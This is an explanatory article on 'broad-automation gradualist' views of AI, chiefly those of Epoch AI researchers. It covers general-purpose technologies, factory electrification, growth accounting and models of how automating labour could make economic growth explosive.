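# Gradualist views of AI that still predict explosive economic growth

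## What do general-purpose technology, explosive growth and a software-only explosion mean?

Gradualist views of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that AI will transform the world by spreading through the economy and taking over ordinary work task by task, much as steam power, electricity and computers spread before it. Many gradualists expect economic growth to stay close to the rates rich countries already know, but one group expects the automation of ordinary work to bring growth perhaps ten times faster than today's and an economy run mostly by AI. Most of this group's members work, or used to work, at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI development. They also doubt that AI will advance rapidly by improving its own software before the rest of the economy has changed much. The group has no settled name, but "broad-automation gradualists" describes it well enough.

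Arguments about AI often conflate three claims: that the transition will be gradual, that its effects will be radical, and that people will lose control of the outcome. None of these implies another. For example, a slow change can be enormous by the time it is complete, and the same people can still be in charge after a fast one.

### General-purpose technologies

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995, identified three features of a general-purpose technology. Most of the economy comes to use it, it keeps improving long after it first appears, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. They called this last effect "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries downstream.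 Their example, quoted in David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, is the electric motor, whose benefits went well beyond cheaper energy because it let engineers design better factories.

The third mark accounts for much of the economic effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that turns mechanical energy into electricity. Better lighting made almost every kind of work easier, and productivity grew faster while bulbs were spreading. Once every workplace had them, productivity stayed at its higher level, but its growth fell back to the old rate. The dynamo kept growth up for longer, because each round of adoption led to new products and new ways of organising work, and because the core technology kept getting cheaper and better. They add a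 third category, inventions that improve research itself, such as the microscope. They judge that generative AI belongs with both the dynamo and the microscope.

The category of general-purpose technologies is broad. The examples that Baily and colleagues adapt from earlier work include the domestication of plants, writing, the steam engine and lean production. As early as 1999, David and Wright worried that such lists had grown too long for every entry to be a separate revolution. The label alone is little help in predicting how large a technology's effect will be, because it covers both agriculture, which transformed human life, and lean production, which transformed some assembly lines.

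### Why factories waited for electricity

The label does carry an expectation about timing, which comes largely from one historical case. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, answered him in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by pointing to the electrification of American factories. An observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electricity. Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to figures from David's article recounted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

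Electric motors had to replace an entire way of building a factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. A broken shaft stopped work in a room, and a broken engine could stop the whole factory.

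When factory owners first adopted electric motors, they replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a professor visiting a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found the motors in the basement, close to the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work on the floor went on as before. Factories later adopted "group drive", in which one motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and then "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

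Unit drive made the heavy overhead shafts unnecessary. David and Wright explain that walls no longer had to support them, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and managers could shut down one section for changes while the rest kept running.

This took forty years because existing plants still worked and scrapping them was not profitable. Industry also needed architects and electrical engineers who knew how to design for the new system. David, quoted by Pethokoukis, explains that they learned this by working out the details in many kinds of plant in many places. Electricity became much cheaper for industrial customers only from about 1914 to 1917. David and Wright report that manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades,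 but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, with growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise just as the new factories became practical. A decade after his first article, David drew a general lesson in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He argued that a new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, and that putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". He was generalising from a handful of cases, and the causes of the delay matter more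 than its length. Old buildings, scarce know-how and expensive power held electricity back, so a technology that met fewer such obstacles could spread faster.

### Where growth comes from

Economists use a few terms to distinguish the sources of growth, and these terms recur throughout the debate about AI. A café with one barista and one coffee machine can illustrate them.

If the café buys a second machine for the same barista, and she serves more customers an hour, the gain comes from capital deepening, which means more equipment for each hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures productivity, tracks this as "capital intensity", the ratio of capital input to hours worked. If instead the barista rearranges the counter and serves more customers an hour with the same equipment, total factor productivity has risen. Its growth is the growth in output that remains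 after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Better technology and organisation contribute to this remainder, but it also includes whatever statisticians have failed to measure.

In 2025, output per hour in US private nonfarm businesses rose by 2.2%. In *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to capital intensity, 0.4 to a more skilled and experienced workforce, and 0.8 to total factor productivity (the parts sum to 2.1 because of rounding).

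The shares of growth that come from capital deepening and from total factor productivity can change a great deal over time. In Devine's historical series for American manufacturing, capital per hour worked nearly quadrupled between 1879 and 1919, while output per hour rose by 87%. Over the next ten years, capital per hour rose by only about 13% and output per hour by 72%. Growth thus relied heavily on capital deepening in the decades of shafts and belts, but came mainly from total factor productivity in the 1920s. David finds the earlier pattern across the American economy from the 1830s to the 1880s, when most of the growth in output per hour came from giving workers more capital. The split matters for AI because research contributes to growth chiefly through total factor productivity, whereas machines that take over ordinary work can also raise output simply by increasing in number.

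How much good the extra machines do depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Back in the café, let one barista and one machine produce one unit of coffee an hour, and suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that both inputs count equally. Output then follows a simple formula, in which M is the number of machines and B the number of baristas:

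output = 2 × M × B ÷ (M + B)

With a hundred machines and one barista, the café makes 1.98 units. With a million machines, it would make just under 2. The barista no longer waits for the machine, but she still has to take the orders and carry the cups, so no number of machines can more than double output. If the elasticity were exactly 1, a hundred machines would raise output tenfold, and if it were 2, about thirtyfold. The scarce input sets a ceiling on output only if the elasticity is below 1.

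Across a whole economy, the inputs are tasks, and economists speak of "weak links" when a few slow or costly tasks limit total output. Jones and Tonetti define the term as an elasticity of substitution among tasks substantially below one. Computing is an example. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

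### Explosive growth and the software-only explosion

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments by two researchers at Epoch AI, defines growth as explosive in any year when gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, exceeds 130% of its previous annual peak after adjusting for inflation. This requires growth of more than 30% in a year, about ten times today's rate, and matches the threshold that the researcher Tom Davidson used in 2021. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries, such as 50% growth after a disaster that halved output. The definition uses output as statistical agencies measure it, so it leaves out benefits that don't appear in the national accounts. It sets no minimum duration, so a burst of automation that raised output this quickly for a few years and then faded would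 still qualify.

Compound growth makes the difference between 3% and 30% larger than it looks.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. According to Jones, the American economy has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, which is enough to make an economy almost twenty times larger. At 30% a year, the same increase would take a little over eleven years.

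A software-only intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in AI ability that comes from AI improving its own software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. AI systems would do the research that improves AI, and each improved system would do that research faster than the last. This process doesn't require new chip factories or an economy that has already automated its ordinary work.

### The puzzle

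People who call AI a general-purpose technology usually predict slow and familiar change. Baily and colleagues are hopeful about generative AI, but they warn that fitting revolutionary technologies into the economy has always been "a protracted process". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, makes the prediction in its title while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a tool that spreads slowly and stays under human control, however large its effects. The history of electricity seems to support these views. In the 1920s, when factories finally saw the gains from electricity, total factor productivity across the American private economy rose by about 22%, or 2% a year, according to estimates that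 David and Wright cite.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. Jones regards AI as in some sense only the latest general-purpose technology, but allows that this time may be different, since no earlier one raised the prospect of machines that can do every task a person can do, and more cheaply. The broad-automation gradualists go further. They expect AI to spread much as electricity did, but to end in far faster growth than electrification produced. They doubt that there will be a software-only explosion, though it looks like the quickest route to such growth.

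## What do the broad-automation gradualists claim?

The broad-automation gradualists claim that AI will speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work, such as making things, organising other workers and keeping machines running. They expect research and development (R&D) to account for only a small part of AI's effect. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, made the fullest case for this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Epoch AI published in March 2025. In April their colleague Tamay Besiroglu summed up the argument by telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

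During the Industrial Revolution, mechanical power grew enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved from the countryside into cities. Besiroglu thinks these other changes may have mattered as much as the engines did. He expects very capable AI to likewise be one change among many, because growth also requires upgraded supply chains, complementary inventions and customers for new products. He doesn't think a shortage of good reasoning is holding back growth today.

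The analogy leaves out the possibility that AI may come to design better AI, which a steam engine could not do for steam engines. Besiroglu and Erdil doubt that this feedback loop would run far on a fixed stock of chips, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. The strength of the analogy depends on whether they are right about this.

Erdil and Barnett were arguing against the heads of the largest AI companies, who emphasize AI's effect on science. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which are fields of research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI comes closer to the gradualists by comparing AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he also expects AI's effect on science to outweigh its other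 effects.

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if it did nothing else. But they deny that R&D would be its most valuable use.

### How much growth comes from research

Their argument starts from US productivity statistics for 1988 to 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, and total factor productivity by about 0.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points of annual growth to privately funded R&D.

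Public R&D needs a separate estimate because, although it makes up only about a quarter of US R&D spending, each dollar may bring more benefit outside the organisation that spends it than a dollar of private R&D does. Erdil and Barnett rely on a 2023 estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens that public R&D accounts for about a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 percentage points a year. All R&D together then contributes 0.4 points a year, which is half of total factor productivity growth but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

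| Source of growth in US output per hour, 1988–2022 | Points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about half |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Other total factor productivity, such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques | 0.4 | about 20% |
| Remainder | about 0.15 | under 10% |

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D. This five-to-one ratio matches the ratio of their contributions to growth, which Erdil and Barnett take as a rough check on the figures. They acknowledge that the check works only if returns diminish equally fast for both kinds of investment.

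This kind of accounting credits capital with some growth that research made possible, since firms bought more equipment partly because better technology had made it worth owning. In a textbook growth model, where capital accumulates as fast as technology makes it profitable, the 0.4 points from R&D would lead to another 0.27 points of capital deepening. Research would then explain about a third of the growth in output per hour instead of a fifth, which is still less than half.

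If AI enlarged one input and left the others alone, the effect would depend on that input's elasticity of output, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. (This differs from the elasticity of substitution.) For labour in the US economy it is about 0.6. Erdil and Barnett think this is probably about five times the figure for R&D, which would put R&D at roughly 0.12. If these elasticities stayed constant, ten times as much labour would multiply output by about four, and ten times as much R&D would multiply it by about 1.3.

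They add that the economy spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on R&D labour. Their rule of thumb is to automate whatever the economy spends the most on. The resulting economy would be much larger and could reinvest its output. Based on growth theory, they expect this to raise growth to perhaps ten times today's rate or more.

Although labour in general has five times the elasticity of R&D, it costs 20 times as much as the labour in R&D, so the first million dollars' worth of extra work would add about four times as much to output in research as elsewhere. Returns to research then diminish faster. On these numbers, AI workers would add more to output in R&D than across the whole economy until they amounted to about 15 times today's research workforce. This estimate is rough because R&D also needs laboratories and equipment, but it means that the case for broad automation is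 strongest once AI labour is abundant, and weaker for the first systems that could do either kind of work.

### Spillovers and cures

One objection is that the statistics undercount research. A discovery helps rival firms, later inventors and customers, none of whom pay the firm that made it, so a company may spend little on R&D even where the benefit to everyone is large. Erdil and Barnett reply that total factor productivity differs between countries and periods for many reasons, so R&D is unlikely to explain most of the variation. They also cite an influential 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, which assumes that R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity. Even with that assumption, they say, the paper's estimates imply an elasticity of only about 0.3 for R&D, roughly equal to capital's and half of labour's.

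The second reply is weaker than it seems. With an elasticity of 0.3, AI workers would add more in R&D than in other work until they amounted to about 360 times today's research workforce, or 18 times the whole labour force. The size of the spillovers therefore matters a great deal, and Erdil and Barnett have better grounds for doubting the high figure than for saying it would make no difference if it were correct.

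They also answer that AI companies will put their systems where customers pay, and customers pay little for benefits that go to other people. In a podcast with Erdil, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away* (2025), Barnett said that even if research has enormous unpriced benefits, Anthropic would have little reason to devote most of its computing power to biology, because it would capture so little of the revenue. This is a good argument about where companies will deploy AI, but it does not show where AI would do the most good. Governments already fund research because markets pay too little for it.

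When Barnett posted the article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether an end to ageing and disease would be worth more to him personally than broad automation. Barnett answered that the article's claim is about economic output, which would rise significantly less from automating R&D alone than from automating labour broadly. He wrote that technological progress could still matter enormously, because it depends on much more than R&D. Someone also has to build the laboratories, make the instruments and get new treatments to patients.

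The reply supports only a narrower version of the claim, in which "most AI value", in the article's title, means most of the value that shows up as output. National accounts record what people spend on a drug and what the survivors go on to produce, but not the value of the extra years of life. A cheap cure for a common cancer might add little to gross world product and still be worth more to most people than several years of ordinary growth.

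### Which work AI takes over first

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job, because they argue that research requires so many different abilities. Many people find the opposite order natural because a scientist's work looks like pure reasoning. If AI did master research long before other jobs, broad automation would matter less, because science would advance quickly while shops and offices carried on as usual, and the resulting inventions would automate everything else later.

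As evidence, they took the tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US occupational survey, and guessed which ones an AI system could do by abstract reasoning alone. Such tasks need only language, logic or mathematics, and include coding and writing reports. O*NET's importance scores show how central each task is to the job.

| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
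| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and its treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments | No |
| 78 | Teach medical and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and physiology in people and animals | No |
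| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and transmission of diseases | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Confer with officials and industry on health standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and others on medical uses of science | Yes |

Only 6 of the 14 tasks passed, and only one of those is among the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they require only abstract reasoning, complex computer use, or physical presence. Much of the work again required more than abstract reasoning.

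Some of the verdicts are debatable, such as that planning a study needs more than reasoning but teaching laboratory procedures to technicians does not. Medical scientists also spend more time on laboratory work than mathematicians or AI researchers. A bigger problem is that the ordering claim compares research with ordinary work, but the evidence covers only research. Nurses, cleaners and electricians also do physical work. The table makes it plausible that AI will do a lot of routine office work before it can run a medical laboratory, but it gives no reason to expect most physical jobs to be automated first.

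In the podcast, Erdil and Barnett gave a more general reason for their ordering. They argued that mathematics impresses people because few can do it, but workers are paid mostly for abilities so common that nobody notices them, such as changing a plan when circumstances change. Erdil said that AI had improved far more slowly at these abilities than at mathematics.

One reader who replied to Barnett on LessWrong thought the article had mistaken the reason for expecting early automation of research. The reader argued that developers will target research because it is so valuable, whether or not it is mostly abstract, so a table about medicine has little bearing on the question. Money spent on automating one narrow task could go instead towards artificial researchers that would automate thousands. AI research looks especially exposed to automation because its staff earn very high salaries, so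 even an expensive AI system could pay for itself. Failed experiments also do little harm, few rules require a person to do the work, and AI companies know the work first-hand.

The same reader argued that people are the bottleneck. Scientists take decades to train, can hold only a few things in mind at once and manage only several hours of hard thinking a day. Erdil and Barnett point out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. But those tools left a human researcher in charge, so they are weak evidence about what would happen without one. Benjamin Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, has built a model in which AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do and on how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In his model, the effect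 could differ between medicine and software.

Erdil and Barnett expect successive waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale, and to change public opinion about AI, before AI brings explosive growth or a great leap in medicine. They think people should plan for AI to take over jobs over several years or even decades. They suggest calling this a "general automation explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion". A run of scientific breakthroughs in a largely unchanged labour market would count against their forecast.

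### Who holds the view

In the podcast, Barnett described the emphasis on ordinary tasks as a "standard Epochean view". Epoch AI's researchers agreed much less about dates. Erdil and Barnett took part because Erdil had the longest timelines at the institute and Barnett had close to the shortest. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, Erdil said in about 35 years and Barnett said in 10 to 15. Barnett thought the gap between his expectations and Amodei's was about as large as the gap between his and Erdil's.

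Besiroglu's view is between theirs, though closer to Erdil's. Erdil told Patel he expected remote work to be fully automated around 2045, meaning that AI could do every task a person could do from a computer. Besiroglu suggested shortening that timeline by about five years, or 20%.

They also differ in how sure they are that capable AI would bring explosive growth. Despite his short timelines, Barnett was only 70 to 80% confident that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would push growth above 30% a year. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Besiroglu gave about a 65% chance to a stricter claim, that once AI does the vast majority of today's tasks, growth will be at least ten times the average of the past century for at least a decade. His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, put the chance at 10 to 20%. So someone can accept the group's account of how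 AI spreads and still think explosive growth is less likely than not.

### Mechanize

Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies that agents able to do standard office work would be more profitable than systems with the scientific talent of a Nobel laureate. Weeks later, they and Besiroglu announced a company that would make training data and tests for automating all work (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*). They equated the size of the market with total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

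Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn tasks by trial and error. Besiroglu said the company would begin with white-collar work, which needs no robots, and its first target was software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The announcement drew angry replies. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Others questioned the integrity of Epoch AI, the nonprofit Besiroglu co-founded in 2022.

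The founders later made the much stronger claim that full automation is both inevitable and desirable (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley, and cite inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. This claim does not follow from the accounting of R&D. A reader could accept every figure in that accounting and still want governments to slow automation or decide who benefits.

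From April 2025 the three also had a financial stake in their thesis. So did Patel, who told his audience he had invested in Mechanize. These stakes are a reason to check their arguments carefully, though the main figures come from public statistics and other economists' estimates.

In August 2026 Google proposed to pay $1.5 billion for Mechanize's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google had completed the deal by 12 September to strengthen its AI coding, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's Chinese-language report on the acquisition (2026). Mechanize was founded on the importance of ordinary work, and Google bought it for its use in programming, the ordinary job closest to AI research.

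### An earlier view that was gradual and radical

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, described AI progress as gradual but radical in its effects in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from slight to overwhelming influence on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries. Christiano instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

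The world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as today, to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense could therefore be over within a few years and still pass well beyond the threshold for explosive growth. The name has caused so much confusion that a later forum post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

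Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that earlier systems had already transformed. In a running commentary on the essay, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect. He wrote that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so he expected growth to stay near 5% until a far more capable system suddenly killed everyone.

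In his essay, Christiano answered the case of the chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected them for usefulness. Developers are trying to make every AI system as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily in AI. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano argues from steady improvement in AI, and his argument would hold even if AI took over research first. Erdil and Barnett argue from the makeup of the economy, where most of the money goes to work unrelated to research. Their argument commits them to a particular order in which AI takes over work, and it makes their case for explosive growth depend on what happens when machines supply the labour.

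## Why would automating labour make growth explosive?

Automating labour could make growth explosive because it would let countries expand their supply of labour by investing, as they already do with factories and power stations. Economists call an input "accumulable" if extra output leads to more of it. Labour contributes more to production than any other input, but in rich countries it isn't accumulable. Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth all start from the possibility that AI will change this.

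### When more output meant more people

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, that extra output used to bring extra labour. Until about 1880, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Then parents in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do any job more cheaply than a person, extra output would bring extra labour again, and Davidson expects by default that growth would accelerate as it did before.

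The historical evidence is mixed. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE matches their ranking by technology in 1500. The theory predicts this, but five regions is a small sample. However, growth rose faster around the Industrial Revolution than David Roodman's model of this feedback predicts, which may mean that something else changed then. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain. The case for explosive growth doesn't depend entirely on these estimates, because models that economists built to explain modern growth also tend to predict it once machines can replace workers.

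Twenty years before Davidson, the economist Robin Hanson reached a similar result in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), using a model he designed to be conservative. He assumed that computer prices keep halving every two years, before and after computers become cheap enough to replace workers. Before that point, world output in his model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows at a rate of 45% and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because employers can expand the machine workforce as fast as they want, and because the economy relies far more on an input that keeps getting much cheaper.

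Hanson took the pace of technological progress as given. When he instead let technology improve with production experience, giving machines work worth about 1% of output cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more than that, the model had no steady growth rate. The model is too sensitive to small changes to give a reliable growth rate.

### Increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu's increasing-returns argument uses a simple description of a fully automated economy:

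output = A × K^β

Here K is the stock of everything that investment can add to, which now includes AI workers as well as machines and buildings. A is total factor productivity, or roughly the level of technology. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K grows. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. That value is a natural starting point because a second copy of every factory and AI worker could produce the same output again. The copies could use the existing designs, since an idea can be used in many places at once.

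Technology improves through research, but new ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

A larger φ means progress slows more as technology advances, and a larger λ means extra spending speeds up research more. If research spending rises by 1%, technology eventually rises by λ/φ percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about 0.32 for the United States, in work that Erdil and Barnett later cited to play down the importance of research.

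Suppose that output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it. In time K doubles too, and technology rises by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If β is 1, output then rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. One doubling of output has led to more than another doubling, so growth accelerates. The general condition is:

λ/φ + β > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If β is exactly 0.68, each doubling leads to one more doubling and growth can hold steady. If β is lower, the feedback fades.

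The same condition helps explain why growth isn't accelerating today. When people supply the labour, investment multiplies only capital, whose exponent is about 0.3 in Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, so the sum is only 0.62. Automating production would raise β and could push the sum well above 1, while automating research alone would leave β, and so the sum, unchanged. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find across growth models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating R&D would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This is good evidence for the gradualists' emphasis on ordinary work, though 0.32 is an average for the whole economy and some fields of research may have higher values.

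The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches 30%. In the review's equations, if β and λ are both 1, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about sixteenfold. An economy growing at 3% when this feedback began would take roughly 120 years to reach 30% growth, while one growing at 10% would take a little under 30 years. Increasing returns can therefore produce explosive growth this century only if something else raises growth substantially first.

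Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument fairly strong because the theory behind it fits several facts about the past. It predicts accelerating growth in the era when technology limited population, slower world growth once population growth slowed, and a long-run ceiling on growth of around 3% a year. They acknowledge that other theories give institutions the central role, and on those theories more AI workers might not be enough to make growth explosive. Davidson gives about a 75% chance that this family of models explains recent growth. Another objection is that output in the equations reaches infinity at a finite date, which is impossible. Davidson replies that every model works only within limits and can still be informative before it reaches them.

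### A fast-growing digital workforce

AI workers could raise growth even if technology stood still, provided they were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a standard production formula:

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

A is now constant, L is the number of workers of either kind, and K is all other capital. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it. Each AI worker costs c dollars to build, and growth is fastest if 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu choose A to match the US economy of 2019, which produced about $20 trillion with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Leaving out wear and tear, they get:

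growth rate = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

Growth passes 30% a year if:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c, they start from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At the hardware prices they used, an AI worker needing that much computation would cost about $15,000. Each dollar invested in AI workers and other capital would then yield about $1.50 of output a year, compared with about 29 cents per dollar of capital in the 2019 figures. An economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year.

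| Cost of an AI worker | Savings rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $5,000 | 9% |

Western countries have often saved about 20% of their output, and several East Asian countries have saved much more. But if the brain does 10^16 calculations a second, at the higher end of Carlsmith's range, an AI worker would cost $150,000. The economy would then have to save everything it produced, so the argument fails.

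The argument could recover as hardware gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices about every two and a half years, which would bring the $150,000 worker below $10,000 in a decade. The argument is therefore stronger for someone who, like Erdil, expects capable AI to take a long time. AI software might also need less computation than a brain to do the same work, and a company can copy its best system as often as it likes.

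The $15,000 figure looks low, however. The review assumes that a chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years, and does the work of about 1.6 brains. This comes to $37,500 per worker over the life of the chip, or $12,500 a year. The formula requires the full cost of adding a worker, not the yearly cost, and at $37,500 the savings rate would have to be about 38%. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, although an industrial welding robot alone costs on the order of $100,000.

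Depreciation and investment delays also matter. If AI workers and other capital lose 30% of their value each year, the required savings rate doubles from 20% to 40%. If investment takes effect with an average lag of a little over three years, growth of 30% drops to about 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect of delays minor compared with their uncertainty about costs. This is fair, since their cost estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the drop still takes growth below the threshold.

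The savings rate may not stay fixed either. Workers finance part of today's investment out of their wages, which automation could shrink. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and artificial labour cover all the investment that continued automation requires. Before that point, very fast automation can undermine its own funding by cutting the wages that people save from. In the paper's model, a shift of income towards the owners of machines can help bring about breakaway even while it lowers output. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula holds the savings rate s constant, so it fits an economy where owners of AI already save heavily better than one where most income still comes from wages.

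Another difficulty is that copying workers mainly yields more of the same goods. If the population doubles and the economy makes twice as much of everything, output doubles but nobody is better off. When the extra workers are AI systems, existing people have to want and consume all the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this and expect it to make explosive growth significantly harder if AI can't speed up research. But they point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would raise output enormously without any new technology.

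### A large jump from partial automation

Explosive growth might not require full automation. Suppose that AI does most tasks in almost unlimited quantity while people go on doing a fraction f of them. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output can rise by a factor of up to:

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well tasks substitute for one another, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1−ρ). When ρ is −1, the elasticity is 0.5, as in the café with one barista. At that elasticity, output rises a hundredfold if people still do a tenth of all tasks (f = 0.1).

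If AI made nine-tenths of tasks abundant, that alone would raise output tenfold. Output would rise another tenfold as the people who used to do those tasks moved into the remaining tenth, which would then have ten times as many workers. The full hundredfold gain requires almost everyone to retrain for work AI can't do, and many people might be unable to.

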